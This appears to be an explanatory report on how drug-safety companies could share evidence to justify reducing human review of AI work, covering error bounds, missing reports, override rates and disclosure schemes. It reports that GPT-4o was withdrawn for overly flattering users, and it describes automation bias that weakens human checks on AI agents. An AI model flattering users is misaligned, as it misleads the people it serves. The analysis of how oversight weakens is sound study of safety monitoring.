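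Its own cases reduce that risk. Before it checks anything, the probability of a rate p is proportional to e^(−20,000p), because an average of 5 in 100,000 is 1 in 20,000. After n clean cases, the company multiplies this by the chance of such a record, e^(−pn). The product is e^(−(20,000 + n)p), which has the same shape with a larger number in it, so:

upper bound = 3 ÷ (20,000 + n)

The other companies' record counts as much as 20,000 clean cases of the company's own. The company then needs only 10,000 clean cases of its own to reach its limit, which takes 20 weeks instead of 60. If one of its cases contains a serious error, it needs about 27,400 in total, which takes 55 weeks.

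How much the others' record is worth depends heavily on how good it is.

| Average rate at the other companies | Worth in clean cases | Own clean cases still needed | Weeks at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 50 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 50,000 | None | 0 |

A company should be suspicious of the last row, where the formula lets it reduce its checking before it has checked a single case, purely because other companies did well. The mathematics is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption that the company resembles the others. A company would be wise to check a minimum number of its own cases first, whatever the formula allows.

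The calculation fails if the company is unlike those that reported, and the formula cannot detect this. Suppose the company's medicines are unusual and its AI makes 20 serious errors per 100,000 cases, twice the limit. The company would still have about a 1 in 7 chance of finding no serious errors in 10,000 cases and wrongly concluding that its AI was safe. If it had ignored the other companies' results and checked 30,000 cases, the chance of this mistake would have been about 1 in 400.

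The average may also be wrong. If it comes from three errors in 60,000 cases, the true average at those companies could be as high as 13 in 100,000. The others' record would then count for fewer than 8,000 clean cases, and the new company would need 45 weeks of its own data instead of 20. That is still less than the 60 weeks it would need without their record, but a company that treats a few early disclosures as settled will stop checking too soon.

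A company can learn from other companies' errors even when their error rates are not useful to it. One rough sign that an AI might be ready to work without human review, Ball and Dal Pan suggest, is that experts who examine its mistakes see no obvious pattern in them. A company whose AI makes two or three serious errors a year can hardly look for a pattern, but six such companies that describe their errors to each other might have fifteen to compare.

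### What silence does to the numbers

All these calculations depend on hearing from the companies that found errors. Suppose ten companies check 5,000 cases each, and seven find no serious error while three find one each.

If only the seven publish, readers see 35,000 cases without an error. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 35,000, or 8.6 in 100,000, which is within the invented company's limit of 10 in 100,000 and so appears to prove safety. If all ten publish, readers see three errors in 50,000 cases. The bound is then 7.75 ÷ 50,000, or 15.5 in 100,000, which is above the limit, so the evidence is insufficient.

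The full results include three errors in 50,000 cases, so the best single estimate of the error rate is 6 in 100,000, which is inside the limit. The results don't show that the AI is unsafe, but the companies need more cases before they can be confident that it is safe.

Data from more companies normally improves the estimate, but can make it worse if companies that find serious errors don't publish. Suppose every company uses an AI with a true rate of 20 serious errors in 100,000 cases, twice the limit. A company that checks 5,000 cases will find one serious error on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. If there are ten such companies and only those with no serious errors publish, about four will publish, and their 20,000 cases will give an upper bound of 15 in 100,000. That is below the true rate but still above the limit, so a careful reader would not reduce checks. With a hundred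 such companies, about 37 would publish, and their 185,000 cases would give an upper bound of 1.6 in 100,000, about a twelfth of the true rate.

None of the 37 companies would have lied. Their results would be what Kristina Dahlin and colleagues call "spurious successes", good outcomes from a faulty process. They use the term in a literature review that the Stockholm School of Economics summarises in *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020). A company usually can't tell whether its own success is spurious, so it needs to see how other companies have failed with the same system.

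Readers can roughly correct for missing reports only if they know how many companies took part and how many cases each one checked. They can then count each missing report as at least one serious error. In the example with ten companies, this gives the right bound, 15.5 in 100,000. In other cases it would be too harsh, since a company may stay silent because its lawyers are slow, or too lenient, since a silent company may have found five errors.

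### After a company has reduced its checking

Sharing saves companies a lot of time before they first reduce oversight, but it arguably matters more afterwards. Suppose a software update introduces a new fault that spoils 1 case in 1,000, or one every two weeks at the invented company. Reviewers who checked every case and caught every error would find the fault after about two weeks and correct the case before it did any harm.

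At 10% sampled review, the company checks 50 of its 500 weekly cases. A faulty case appears in the sample once every 20 weeks on average. By then the fault will have spoiled about ten cases, nine of which nobody checked. There is a 37% chance that the company hasn't seen the fault after 20 weeks, and a 5% chance that it still hasn't after 60.

Suppose that six companies have the same fault and immediately tell each other what they find. Together they check 300 cases a week and see the fault after a little over three weeks on average. If they all fix it at once, it will have spoiled about ten cases across the six companies. If each company had waited to discover it alone, the total would have been about 60.

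| Checking | One company alone | Six companies that share |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 2 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 10% of cases | 20 weeks | 3.3 weeks |

Pooling cuts the wait to a sixth in both rows. In the second row, that removes nearly 17 weeks in which unchecked errors would take effect. In the first, it removes less than two weeks, and reviewers would have corrected the errors anyway.

The gain disappears if the companies are slow to report. If they exchange findings once a quarter, it takes an average of six and a half weeks for the others to hear of a discovery, about twice as long as the six companies took to make it. A system that works well for collecting evidence on error rates might therefore be useless for warning companies of new problems.

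Pooling also helps only with faults that the companies have in common. If a fault comes from one company's own instructions to the model, the other five will not find it however many cases they check. Each company therefore has reason to return to closer checking after making its own changes, even if the exchange is good.

Collecting the evidence for a second reduction could take much longer. At 50 checked cases a week, the company would need 600 weeks, or eleven and a half years, to collect another 30,000 clean cases. Six companies pooling their cases would need 100 weeks. The earlier cases from full checking still count if the software and the reports have stayed the same. After a major change, though, a lone company at 10% review can't realistically collect the evidence for a lower level. It would have to return to full checking for a while or rely partly on other companies' evidence.

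### Whether organisations learn from each other's failures

These calculations show how much information a pool contains, but not whether companies would use it. The most relevant research on that question comes from industries with long public records of accidents. The studies below are evidence of how organisations behave, but none concerns human oversight of AI, so they do not show how much checking is safe.

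The most encouraging result comes from US freight railroads. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that from 1975 to 2001 these railroads learned more from each other's accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through outside agencies, which investigated accidents and then made recommendations or changed the rules. Dahlin and Baum conclude that learning from failures is too important to leave to organisations alone. For AI oversight, this suggests that a table of other companies' error counts may achieve less than a recommendation based on it.

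*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* covers the accident costs of the largest freight railroads over the same years. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of others. A drug company whose AI is performing as expected may therefore pay little attention to a competitor's warning, even though that is when it is most likely to be planning to reduce human oversight. The two railway studies cover the same industry and period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of two separate industries would be.

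The evidence from airlines is more mixed. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Across all airlines, each earlier accident or incident at an airline was associated with about 0.04 fewer per 100,000 departures later, a small effect compared with the average of about 4. The experience of the industry as a whole had no detectable effect.

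Haunschild and Sullivan found a different result when they separated airlines with varied fleets from those that flew only one or a few types of aircraft. Among airlines with varied fleets, accident and incident rates fell as the industry gained experience. They estimated that each doubling of the industry's total miles was associated with about two fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, at airlines that averaged only 2.8. Learning alone could not plausibly explain so large a drop. Haunschild and Sullivan say that their measure of industry experience also reflects better technology and changes in regulation. It counts miles flown by all airlines, not the accidents other airlines had or the reports anyone read.

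When Haunschild and Sullivan divided the airlines in other ways, only the large major carriers appeared to learn from the industry's experience. They suggest that these carriers may have better access to industry information, departments that analyse it, and more pressure from regulators to respond. This is discouraging for small drug companies. A company with 50 reports a week would need 600 weeks of full checking to collect 30,000 clean cases, so it could gain the most from a pool, but it may have nobody with the time to read the pool's reports.

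The same study gives a reason to share the causes of errors as well as their number. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had lower accident and incident rates afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety went with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. One airline executive told the researchers about two accidents within a year that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. After either accident alone, the airline might have blamed the pilot or the mechanics, but it eventually traced both to a culture that put departing on time first.

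A drug company with two or three serious errors a year rarely sees enough variety for this kind of comparison. Other companies' failures could supply that variety, but this is an extrapolation, because the finding concerns the variety of an airline's own accidents. The finding also held mainly for airlines with uniform fleets.

Research on rocket launches bears on whether companies should share failures or successes. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, found that organisations in the orbital launch industry learned more effectively from failures than from successes. *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business's summary of the paper, puts the sample at more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. A year later, organisations had kept 89% of what they learned from a failure but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

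These figures cover organisations' own launches, so they don't show that a competitor's failure is equally memorable. About one launch in eleven failed, and each failure was spectacular and hard to hide. An AI marking a serious case as non-serious is much rarer and produces no visible sign of failure. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) also acknowledges that organisations in other fields may learn from success.

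In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) used ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, the opposite of what Madsen and Desai found for launches. But they learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. The result may not carry over to companies, because individual surgeons may find it painful to examine their own mistakes, but it fits the idea that a pool should collect failures first.

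The launch research also identifies a problem for companies that still check all of their AI's work. On a flight of the space shuttle Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. When insulation broke off on Columbia's next flight, the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, and a major investigation followed. Under full checking, almost every AI error that people notice is a near miss like the one on Atlantis, because a reviewer corrects it before it does harm. A company that records only actual harm would therefore have almost nothing to report from the period when it learns the most about its AI.

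Companies can also lose lessons they have learned. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of software engineers, found that staff turnover, scattered documentation and weakly enforced procedures undermined systematic learning from failures. Engineers will probably forget lessons from other companies' failures even faster than lessons from their own.

Sometimes a company has the information and does not act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan mention the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. Only a few airlines have ever flown Concorde, so these two companies and their systems were about as alike as any industry's are likely to be.

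## Writing a disclosure that another company can use

Two drug companies with similar AI will rarely be as alike as two airlines that both flew Concorde. A company that reads "we halved our checking and had no problems" can't tell whether the result applies to its own system unless it also knows what the AI was doing, how many cases it handled and whether anyone would have noticed a problem.

Requiring companies to publish figures does not solve this by itself. For more than ten years, California required self-driving car companies to publish figures, and then it dropped the main one.

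### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their "disengagements" each year, meaning how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. They also reported where and in what conditions each one happened, and how far their cars had driven. The cars drove a total of more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

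Anyone with these reports could rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The department warned against this, saying the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The main problem was what counted as a disengagement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced the reports, says companies had to include precautionary and routine takeovers as well as those that followed a failure. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each has five software failures. Drivers at one company also take over 95 times as a precaution, for example near schools, while drivers at the other do so five times. The cautious company reports 100 disengagements and the other reports 10, although their software is equally reliable. A manager worried about the published figure would have had a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before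 taking over.

The reports also left out a lot of driving, because companies did not have to include private roads, other states, simulations, or cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows use beyond testing. The record therefore ended when a company moved its cars out of testing, which is when other companies might most want to know how well lighter supervision was working.

The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. It dropped disengagement reports, the annual reports of takeovers, because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. They must also report collisions, miles travelled and cars that get stuck, according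 to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, and some of these duties continue after deployment. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a late draft that replaced the annual disengagement report with monthly reports during driverless testing and quarterly reports after deployment.

Companies that want to compare oversight levels could copy the new reporting templates. Each has a data dictionary that gives the name, format and unit of every field. The definition of a hard-braking event is also a good model. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Nobody has to decide whether the event was a "concern", so two companies whose cars brake in the same way will report the same number.

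The measure of system failures leaves more room for judgement, since a company still has to decide why its driver took over. The industry had argued for this measure and against expanding disengagement reports. It may well be the better measure anyway, but the rules are too new for anyone to know whether companies apply it consistently.

The department had proposed that companies describe the causes of every hard-braking event and what they did about them, but it withdrew the proposal because the work is slow and manual. Making the same concession in a disclosure between companies would be a mistake. The department can still demand details of any incident, but a drug company reading another's disclosure cannot, so the disclosure needs to include the causes from the start.

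### Why the override rate misleads

The drug company has its own version of the disengagement count. The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to collect, and a falling rate looks like progress. But if reviewers change only outputs that are wrong, then:

override rate = AI's error rate × reviewers' catch rate

The override rate, the share of reports that reviewers correct, falls when the AI improves, but also when reviewers stop looking for mistakes. Suppose the AI makes ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date, in 25 of 500 weekly reports. Reviewers correct 20 of them, an override rate of 4%. A year later they correct only 4 a week, or 0.8%, and either cause could explain the drop.

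| | Reports with errors | Catch rate | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| A year later, if the AI improved | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| A year later, if reviewers stopped looking | 25 | 16% | 4 | 21 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but 21 times as many errors get through in the last row. A company in that position could cut its checking and see almost no change in its results, because the checking had already nearly stopped working. It could then sincerely but wrongly disclose that it had safely reduced oversight.

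Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can reduce the catch rate this much or more. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, includes a large experiment on this bias. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it acts.

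Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%.

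The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the decline reflects which testers got that far rather than how long they had worked.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Trained drug-safety staff do a different job, and 13.6% is no guide to their catch rate. But their attention may fade in a similar way, so a company that plants errors to measure its catch rate should spread them over the working day. Testing only in the first hour might give too high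 a figure.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic says most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone isn't evidence that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with, but the rejection rates aren't enough to tell which.

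Override rates can even rise as people check less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt than users who only watch. Companies at different oversight levels therefore can't compare how often their staff step in.

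The same study found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that people allow models less freedom than the models could handle. That may be true, but a reader also needs figures on errors to judge whether people were right to allow the freedom they did.

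### What goes wrong when a field is missing

Two CIOMS tables are a good starting point for a disclosure in drug safety. One lists ten things to disclose about an AI model, from its intended use to its known limitations. The other lists eight things about its performance, including examples of correct and incorrect output and how the company sampled its test cases. The tables help a reader judge an AI, but not another company's decision to check it less, because they leave out the previous oversight level, the time spent at each level, the catch rate, rollback triggers and failed attempts. Some of their items matter less here, such as the model's internal structure, which a company that buys its AI may not know.

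If a disclosure doesn't describe the task and the consequence of an error, a reader may copy the level of human oversight from a harmless task to a dangerous one. "Our AI processes side-effect reports" could refer to recording the reporter's occupation or to deciding whether a reaction was life-threatening. The setting matters too. California lets makers of self-driving trucks count some test miles from other states if the conditions are comparable, and lists what to compare, including road type, speed, climate and signs. A drug company's list might cover the type of medicine, the source of the reports and their language.

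The CIOMS model table covers whether the AI runs alone or with people in or on the loop, and how competent those people must be. But the current oversight level alone doesn't show whether the company started with full checking and reduced it, or never checked every case. Only a company that once checked every case knows what its AI did in all of them. The stated level should also reflect what staff actually do. Claude Code asked for approval by default, yet Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses those requests.

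A report of "no serious errors" means little without the number of cases. Finding none in 1,000 cases is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000, thirty times the invented company's limit. In its text, CIOMS calls for test sets large enough to give reliable estimates, but its performance table doesn't explicitly list their size as something to report.

The table does have a place to state how common the AI's target was in the test set. Suppose an AI that flags reports involving pregnancy finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If half the reports in a test set involve pregnancy, about 99% of its flags will be correct. If only 1 in 200 does, as might be true in daily work, about 31% will be correct. A reader who saw only the test result would expect far fewer of the AI's flags to be wrong than will be in daily work.

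Two companies can also report different serious-error rates because they define errors differently. CIOMS notes that organisations disagree about how sure they must be before calling two reports duplicates, and that one organisation may use different standards for different purposes. The rate also depends on the denominator. If 25 of 500 reports each contain one wrong field, and each report has 200 fields, the error rate is 5% when counted by report and 0.025% when counted by field.

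Examples of errors help where a definition is too vague. CIOMS describes software that removes personal data from reports. Users may stop trusting it if it makes a mistake as basic as leaving in a full name after "Mr". If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may not know whether these are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Each counts as one missed item, but the first should worry another company much more.

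Without a catch rate, a serious-error rate includes only the errors that somebody noticed. The disclosure should give the number of planted errors as well as the percentage caught, since 8 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 160 out of 200. It should also say who the reviewers were. CIOMS wants the people in a test to have the same qualifications as those who will do the work, and it acknowledges that the drug safety field has little experience testing people and AI together.

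If a disclosure omits the model and version, readers can't tell whether the evidence applies to their own system or whether they can pool it with their own evidence. CIOMS asks for the versions of standard components, the date of access, any custom settings and, for generative AI, the prompts. Even this may not be enough, because a generative model can give different answers to the same input. CIOMS suggests keeping a set of known inputs and outputs and running it whenever the AI changes. Two companies could run the same set, made of invented reports, to check that their systems behave alike before combining their results.

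A reader who doesn't know how long the company spent at each level of oversight may mistake a new arrangement for a proven one. A company could truthfully write "We reduced checking and found no serious errors" after three weeks, when the follow-up letters that would expose an error may not have arrived.

A disclosure needs to include the actual numbers for each rollback trigger. A trigger may never have fired because the AI works well, or because the company set it so loosely that almost nothing would fire it. Anthropic publishes these numbers for Claude Code's automatic mode, in which the agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Another company can see how strict these limits are and decide whether it wants stricter ones. If a trigger fired, readers also need to know why and what the company did next.

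Companies will be more reluctant to fill in the field for failed attempts than any other. If they leave it blank, a reader sees the level of oversight that worked but not the similar one that didn't, and may repeat the mistake. The entry should include the cause of each failure so that others can test for it.

### A completed disclosure

The example below is for the invented drug company, and all its figures are invented. It leaves out costs, staff numbers and future plans, which are risky for rivals to exchange.

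The company found no serious errors in 39,000 fully checked reports. Its reviewers caught 170 of 200 planted errors, or 85%, but a test of this size could easily give that result if the true catch rate were a little lower. The company therefore used 80%, which gives an upper bound on the serious error rate of 3 ÷ (0.80 × 39,000), or 9.6 in 100,000, just under its limit of 10 in 100,000.

| Field | Disclosure, as of 27 September 2026 |
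|---|---|
| Task | The AI extracts the patient, medicine and reaction from side-effect reports and marks each case as serious or non-serious. |
| Setting | 500 reports a week, in English, from doctors and patients. Established medicines only; no clinical-trial cases. |
| Worst consequence of an error | A serious case marked non-serious, so that the company notices a new danger late. |
| Model and version | ExampleReader 2.1, with the same prompt and settings since 1 July 2024. |
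| Level before | Staff checked every report before it took effect. |
| Level now | Staff check all reports marked non-serious (about 300 a week) and a random 50 of the 200 or so marked serious. |
| Time at each level | Full checking for 78 weeks, to 28 December 2025. Since then, 35 weeks at the new level and 4 weeks back at full checking. |
| Cases | 39,000 before the change, all checked. 19,500 since, of which staff checked 14,250. |
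| Definition of a serious error | A serious case marked non-serious, or a reaction recorded against the wrong medicine. Counted per report, before human correction. |
| Serious errors | None found before the change; upper bound 9.6 in 100,000. None found since, but follow-up letters can take three months, so errors from recent weeks may still appear. |
| Catch rate | 170 of 200 planted serious errors, spread over 78 weeks and all hours of the working day. The usual reviewers took part and did not know which reports were tests. Planted errors were more common than real ones, so the true catch rate may be lower. |
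| Rollback triggers | Any serious error, or ordinary errors in 8 or more of the 50 sampled reports in one week. Either returns all reports to full checking. |
| Triggers fired | Once, in April 2026, after ordinary errors in 9 of 50 sampled reports. A partner company had rearranged its reporting form. Staff corrected the import template and checked every report for four weeks. |
| Failed attempts | One, with version 2.0. After 26 weeks without a known serious error, staff began checking a random half of all reports. Nine weeks later, a doctor's letter revealed a hospital admission that the AI had marked non-serious in an unchecked report. The admission appeared only in an attached discharge letter, which version 2.0 did not read. The company returned to full checking. Its 13,000 clean reports had supported an upper bound of only 23 in 100,000 at best, so the reduction was premature. |
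| Advice to readers | Test whether your AI reads attachments before you reduce checking. |

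## Choosing who receives the disclosure

The invented company's disclosure mentions a hospital admission that its AI marked as non-serious in a report nobody checked. Another company with the same software could use that entry to test whether its own AI reads attachments. An inspector could ask whether the company reported the case to the regulator on time. A journalist might see a scandal, and a rival might skip to the row giving the share of reports that staff still check.

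The company can publish the disclosure, present it to a regulator, share it inside a members-only industry body, or give it to a trusted intermediary, which collects companies' reports, removes identifying details and returns combined findings. No standing scheme for sharing oversight levels appears to exist, so most of the evidence on these options comes from schemes that share other kinds of information.

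### Publication

Anyone can read a published disclosure, including customers, investors and lawyers looking for clients. The company can protect itself only by controlling the wording, and it can't count on getting anything in return. In the textbook model of two competitors, if only one company discloses, it loses profit to its rival.

AI developers' reports on misuse of their models show what companies publish when they choose for themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists eight such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, two from Anthropic, one from Google and none from xAI. The reports mostly describe what criminals or foreign governments tried to do and how the company stopped them. Such accounts are much easier to publish than failures of the company's own checks.

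Companies sometimes publish their own failures. OpenAI told the institute that it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and also published an explanation. But users had noticed the flattery themselves. If a drug company went back to checking every report, nobody outside the company would notice, so it would not face the same pressure to explain.

Anthropic's data on how people supervise Claude Code comes closest to a published oversight level, but it describes users of a product Anthropic sells, not Anthropic's own staff. A bank would have far more to lose by publishing how rarely its own staff check loan decisions.

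Making publication compulsory would deal with silence but not with misreading, as California's disengagement reports showed.

Publication suits material that is useful to everyone and does little harm to the company revealing it, such as a definition of a serious error or a method for planting test errors. Small companies would benefit most, because they may not belong to any industry body.

### A regulator's programme

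Drug companies could present their oversight levels at the FDA's voluntary meetings on AI in drug safety, held under its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program. Their software suppliers can also take part. The FDA's *CDER Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program (EDSTP)* lists human-led governance among the agency's topics of interest. However, companies don't have to include an oversight level, a catch rate or a failed attempt to reduce oversight in either the five-page meeting request or the material due before the meeting.

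Competitors would learn very little from such a meeting. The FDA does not intend to volunteer the companies' names or what they tell it. It may publish the number of participants and the general subjects, such as "using AI to augment human review of adverse event reports".

The company is less well protected from the FDA itself. Staff from the programme that inspects companies' side-effect reporting can attend the meeting, and the terms don't promise that the FDA will overlook a violation that comes up. In drug safety, a company that marked a serious case as non-serious may also have reported it too late. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the invented company to present its 35 good weeks and leave out the hospital admission.

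In return, the company gets up to 90 minutes of conversation. According to the FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings (EDSTM)*, the meetings are not a way to find out whether a technology is acceptable, although the agency expects them to help it give such advice later. The agency does share some general lessons from the meetings, and the agenda for an FDA (2026) conference in May included a 40-minute session on them.

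Officials have at least indicated what they would want to know. Robert Ball, who wrote with Dal Pan about validating AI, says in the FDA's *CDER's Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meeting Program* that people and AI together should perform at least as well as people alone. A company that wants the FDA to accept less checking would therefore need to measure how well its staff performed before they had the AI. The invented company's disclosure doesn't include that measurement.

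The programme is also small. The FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings; Program Announcement* (2024) limited it to nine participants a year, because US law requires special clearance before an agency collects information from ten or more. In February 2026 the FDA sought that clearance and estimated that it would receive 25 requests and hold 12 meetings a year (FDA, 2026). At 90 minutes each, the meetings would total 18 hours a year for the whole industry.

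The programme would also be too slow for urgent warnings. Companies apply by quarterly deadlines, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days of each one. A company that discovered a fault the day after a deadline could wait four and a half months to hear whether it had a meeting. Six companies that warned each other directly would normally have found a shared fault long before then.

Even with more meetings, the way the FDA selects companies would make pooling difficult. It considers what it already knows about a topic and how similar a technology is to others it has discussed, presumably to avoid repetition. That is sensible for an agency that wants a broad view of the field, but pooling requires nearly the same information from six companies with the same AI, and the FDA might not meet with the sixth.

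Financial regulators have gone further by watching companies use AI on real customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its AI Live Testing scheme in 2025. Firms that are ready to use an AI system try it in the market and discuss their tests and safeguards with FCA staff, while the usual rules still apply. A bank in the scheme could learn whether the regulator is comfortable with its level of human review, but other banks would see only the general lessons the FCA publishes.

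The FCA has a reason to ask about oversight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from a review for the FCA that the people responsible for an AI's decisions may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". A testing scheme could show at what level of checking that happens, but it would help other banks only if it recorded the level in the same way for every firm and published the results.

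### A trusted intermediary

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company but had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake. The plane hit the mountain and all 92 people aboard died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme five months later. NASA has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA still helps fund it, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

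Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report to NASA voluntarily. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. It removes the names of both people and companies, according to another NASA presentation (2021).

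The FAA also limits punishment. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

A pilot who has made an honest mistake is therefore better off reporting it. But the FAA warns that NASA refers reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

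Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total passed two million. This is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, or at least value the protection, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

Participants receive alerts, a monthly newsletter and access to a public database. By the end of 2023 NASA had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can. For example, after a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint a large X and move it closer to the runway edge. Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned largely through outside agencies, which suggests that turning reports into specific requests is worth funding.

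The system works less well as a source of statistics because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the number of reports as statistically valid when it isn't. This weakness would be unacceptable in an exchange of oversight levels, because an error count is almost useless for judging safety without the total number of cases.

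A system like the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) could still collect failures in AI oversight. Reviewers could report failures that management would prefer to leave out, since they may notice when a company has stopped checking something it should check. But a system that destroys its original reports can't add later evidence to them, such as a doctor's letter that arrives after three months and reveals an error in a week that had appeared error-free.

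A second aviation scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), comes closer to pooling. The FAA and airlines began it in 2007 to combine data from aircraft recorders with reports that airlines collect from their staff. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data and does not show one airline what another contributed. An airline can compare its own rate of an event, such as unstable landing approaches, with the rate across all participants.

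ASIAS covers flight safety and does not collect data on how much people check an AI's work, but its design would suit the calculations for pooled evidence. An intermediary like it would know how many companies take part, how many cases each one checked and which have stopped reporting. It could publish the number that have stopped without naming them, so that readers could correct for failures missing from the data.

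Hiding identities is harder when a pool is small. Suppose an intermediary announces that its members found three serious errors in 60,000 cases. A company that contributed 10,000 cases with no serious errors can subtract them and learn that the other members found three in 50,000. In a pool of six, the company can't tell which of the other five found the errors, but in a pool of two it learns the other member's exact record.

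Details can also identify a company. The invented company went back to full checking in April 2026 because a partner had rearranged a form, and that partner would recognise the story. The intermediary could leave out the month and write only that "a change in an incoming form caused ordinary errors", which would lose very little of use to other companies.

### Visits by other companies

The American nuclear industry sends people to check what companies report about themselves, which neither aviation scheme does. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years to watch people work and interview them.

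INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The operator receives the full findings in confidence, and the heads of the companies learn at a closed meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the rating when it sets premiums. So although the public never sees the rating, a plant manager has to worry about how other operators and the company's chief executive will react to it, and how it will affect premiums.

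INPO does not rate the oversight of AI, but visits of this kind could test a company's catch rate independently, which a written disclosure can't do. A company that measures its own catch rate chooses which errors to plant and when. Visitors could plant their own errors and watch whether reviewers open the source document or just click "approve". In three days at the invented company, two visitors could learn whether its 85% catch rate was believable.

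Confidential peer review can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had developed over several years while both the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer review body, and the federal regulator were visiting the plant. Because INPO's findings are confidential, outsiders also have little way to judge whether its reviewers are strict enough.

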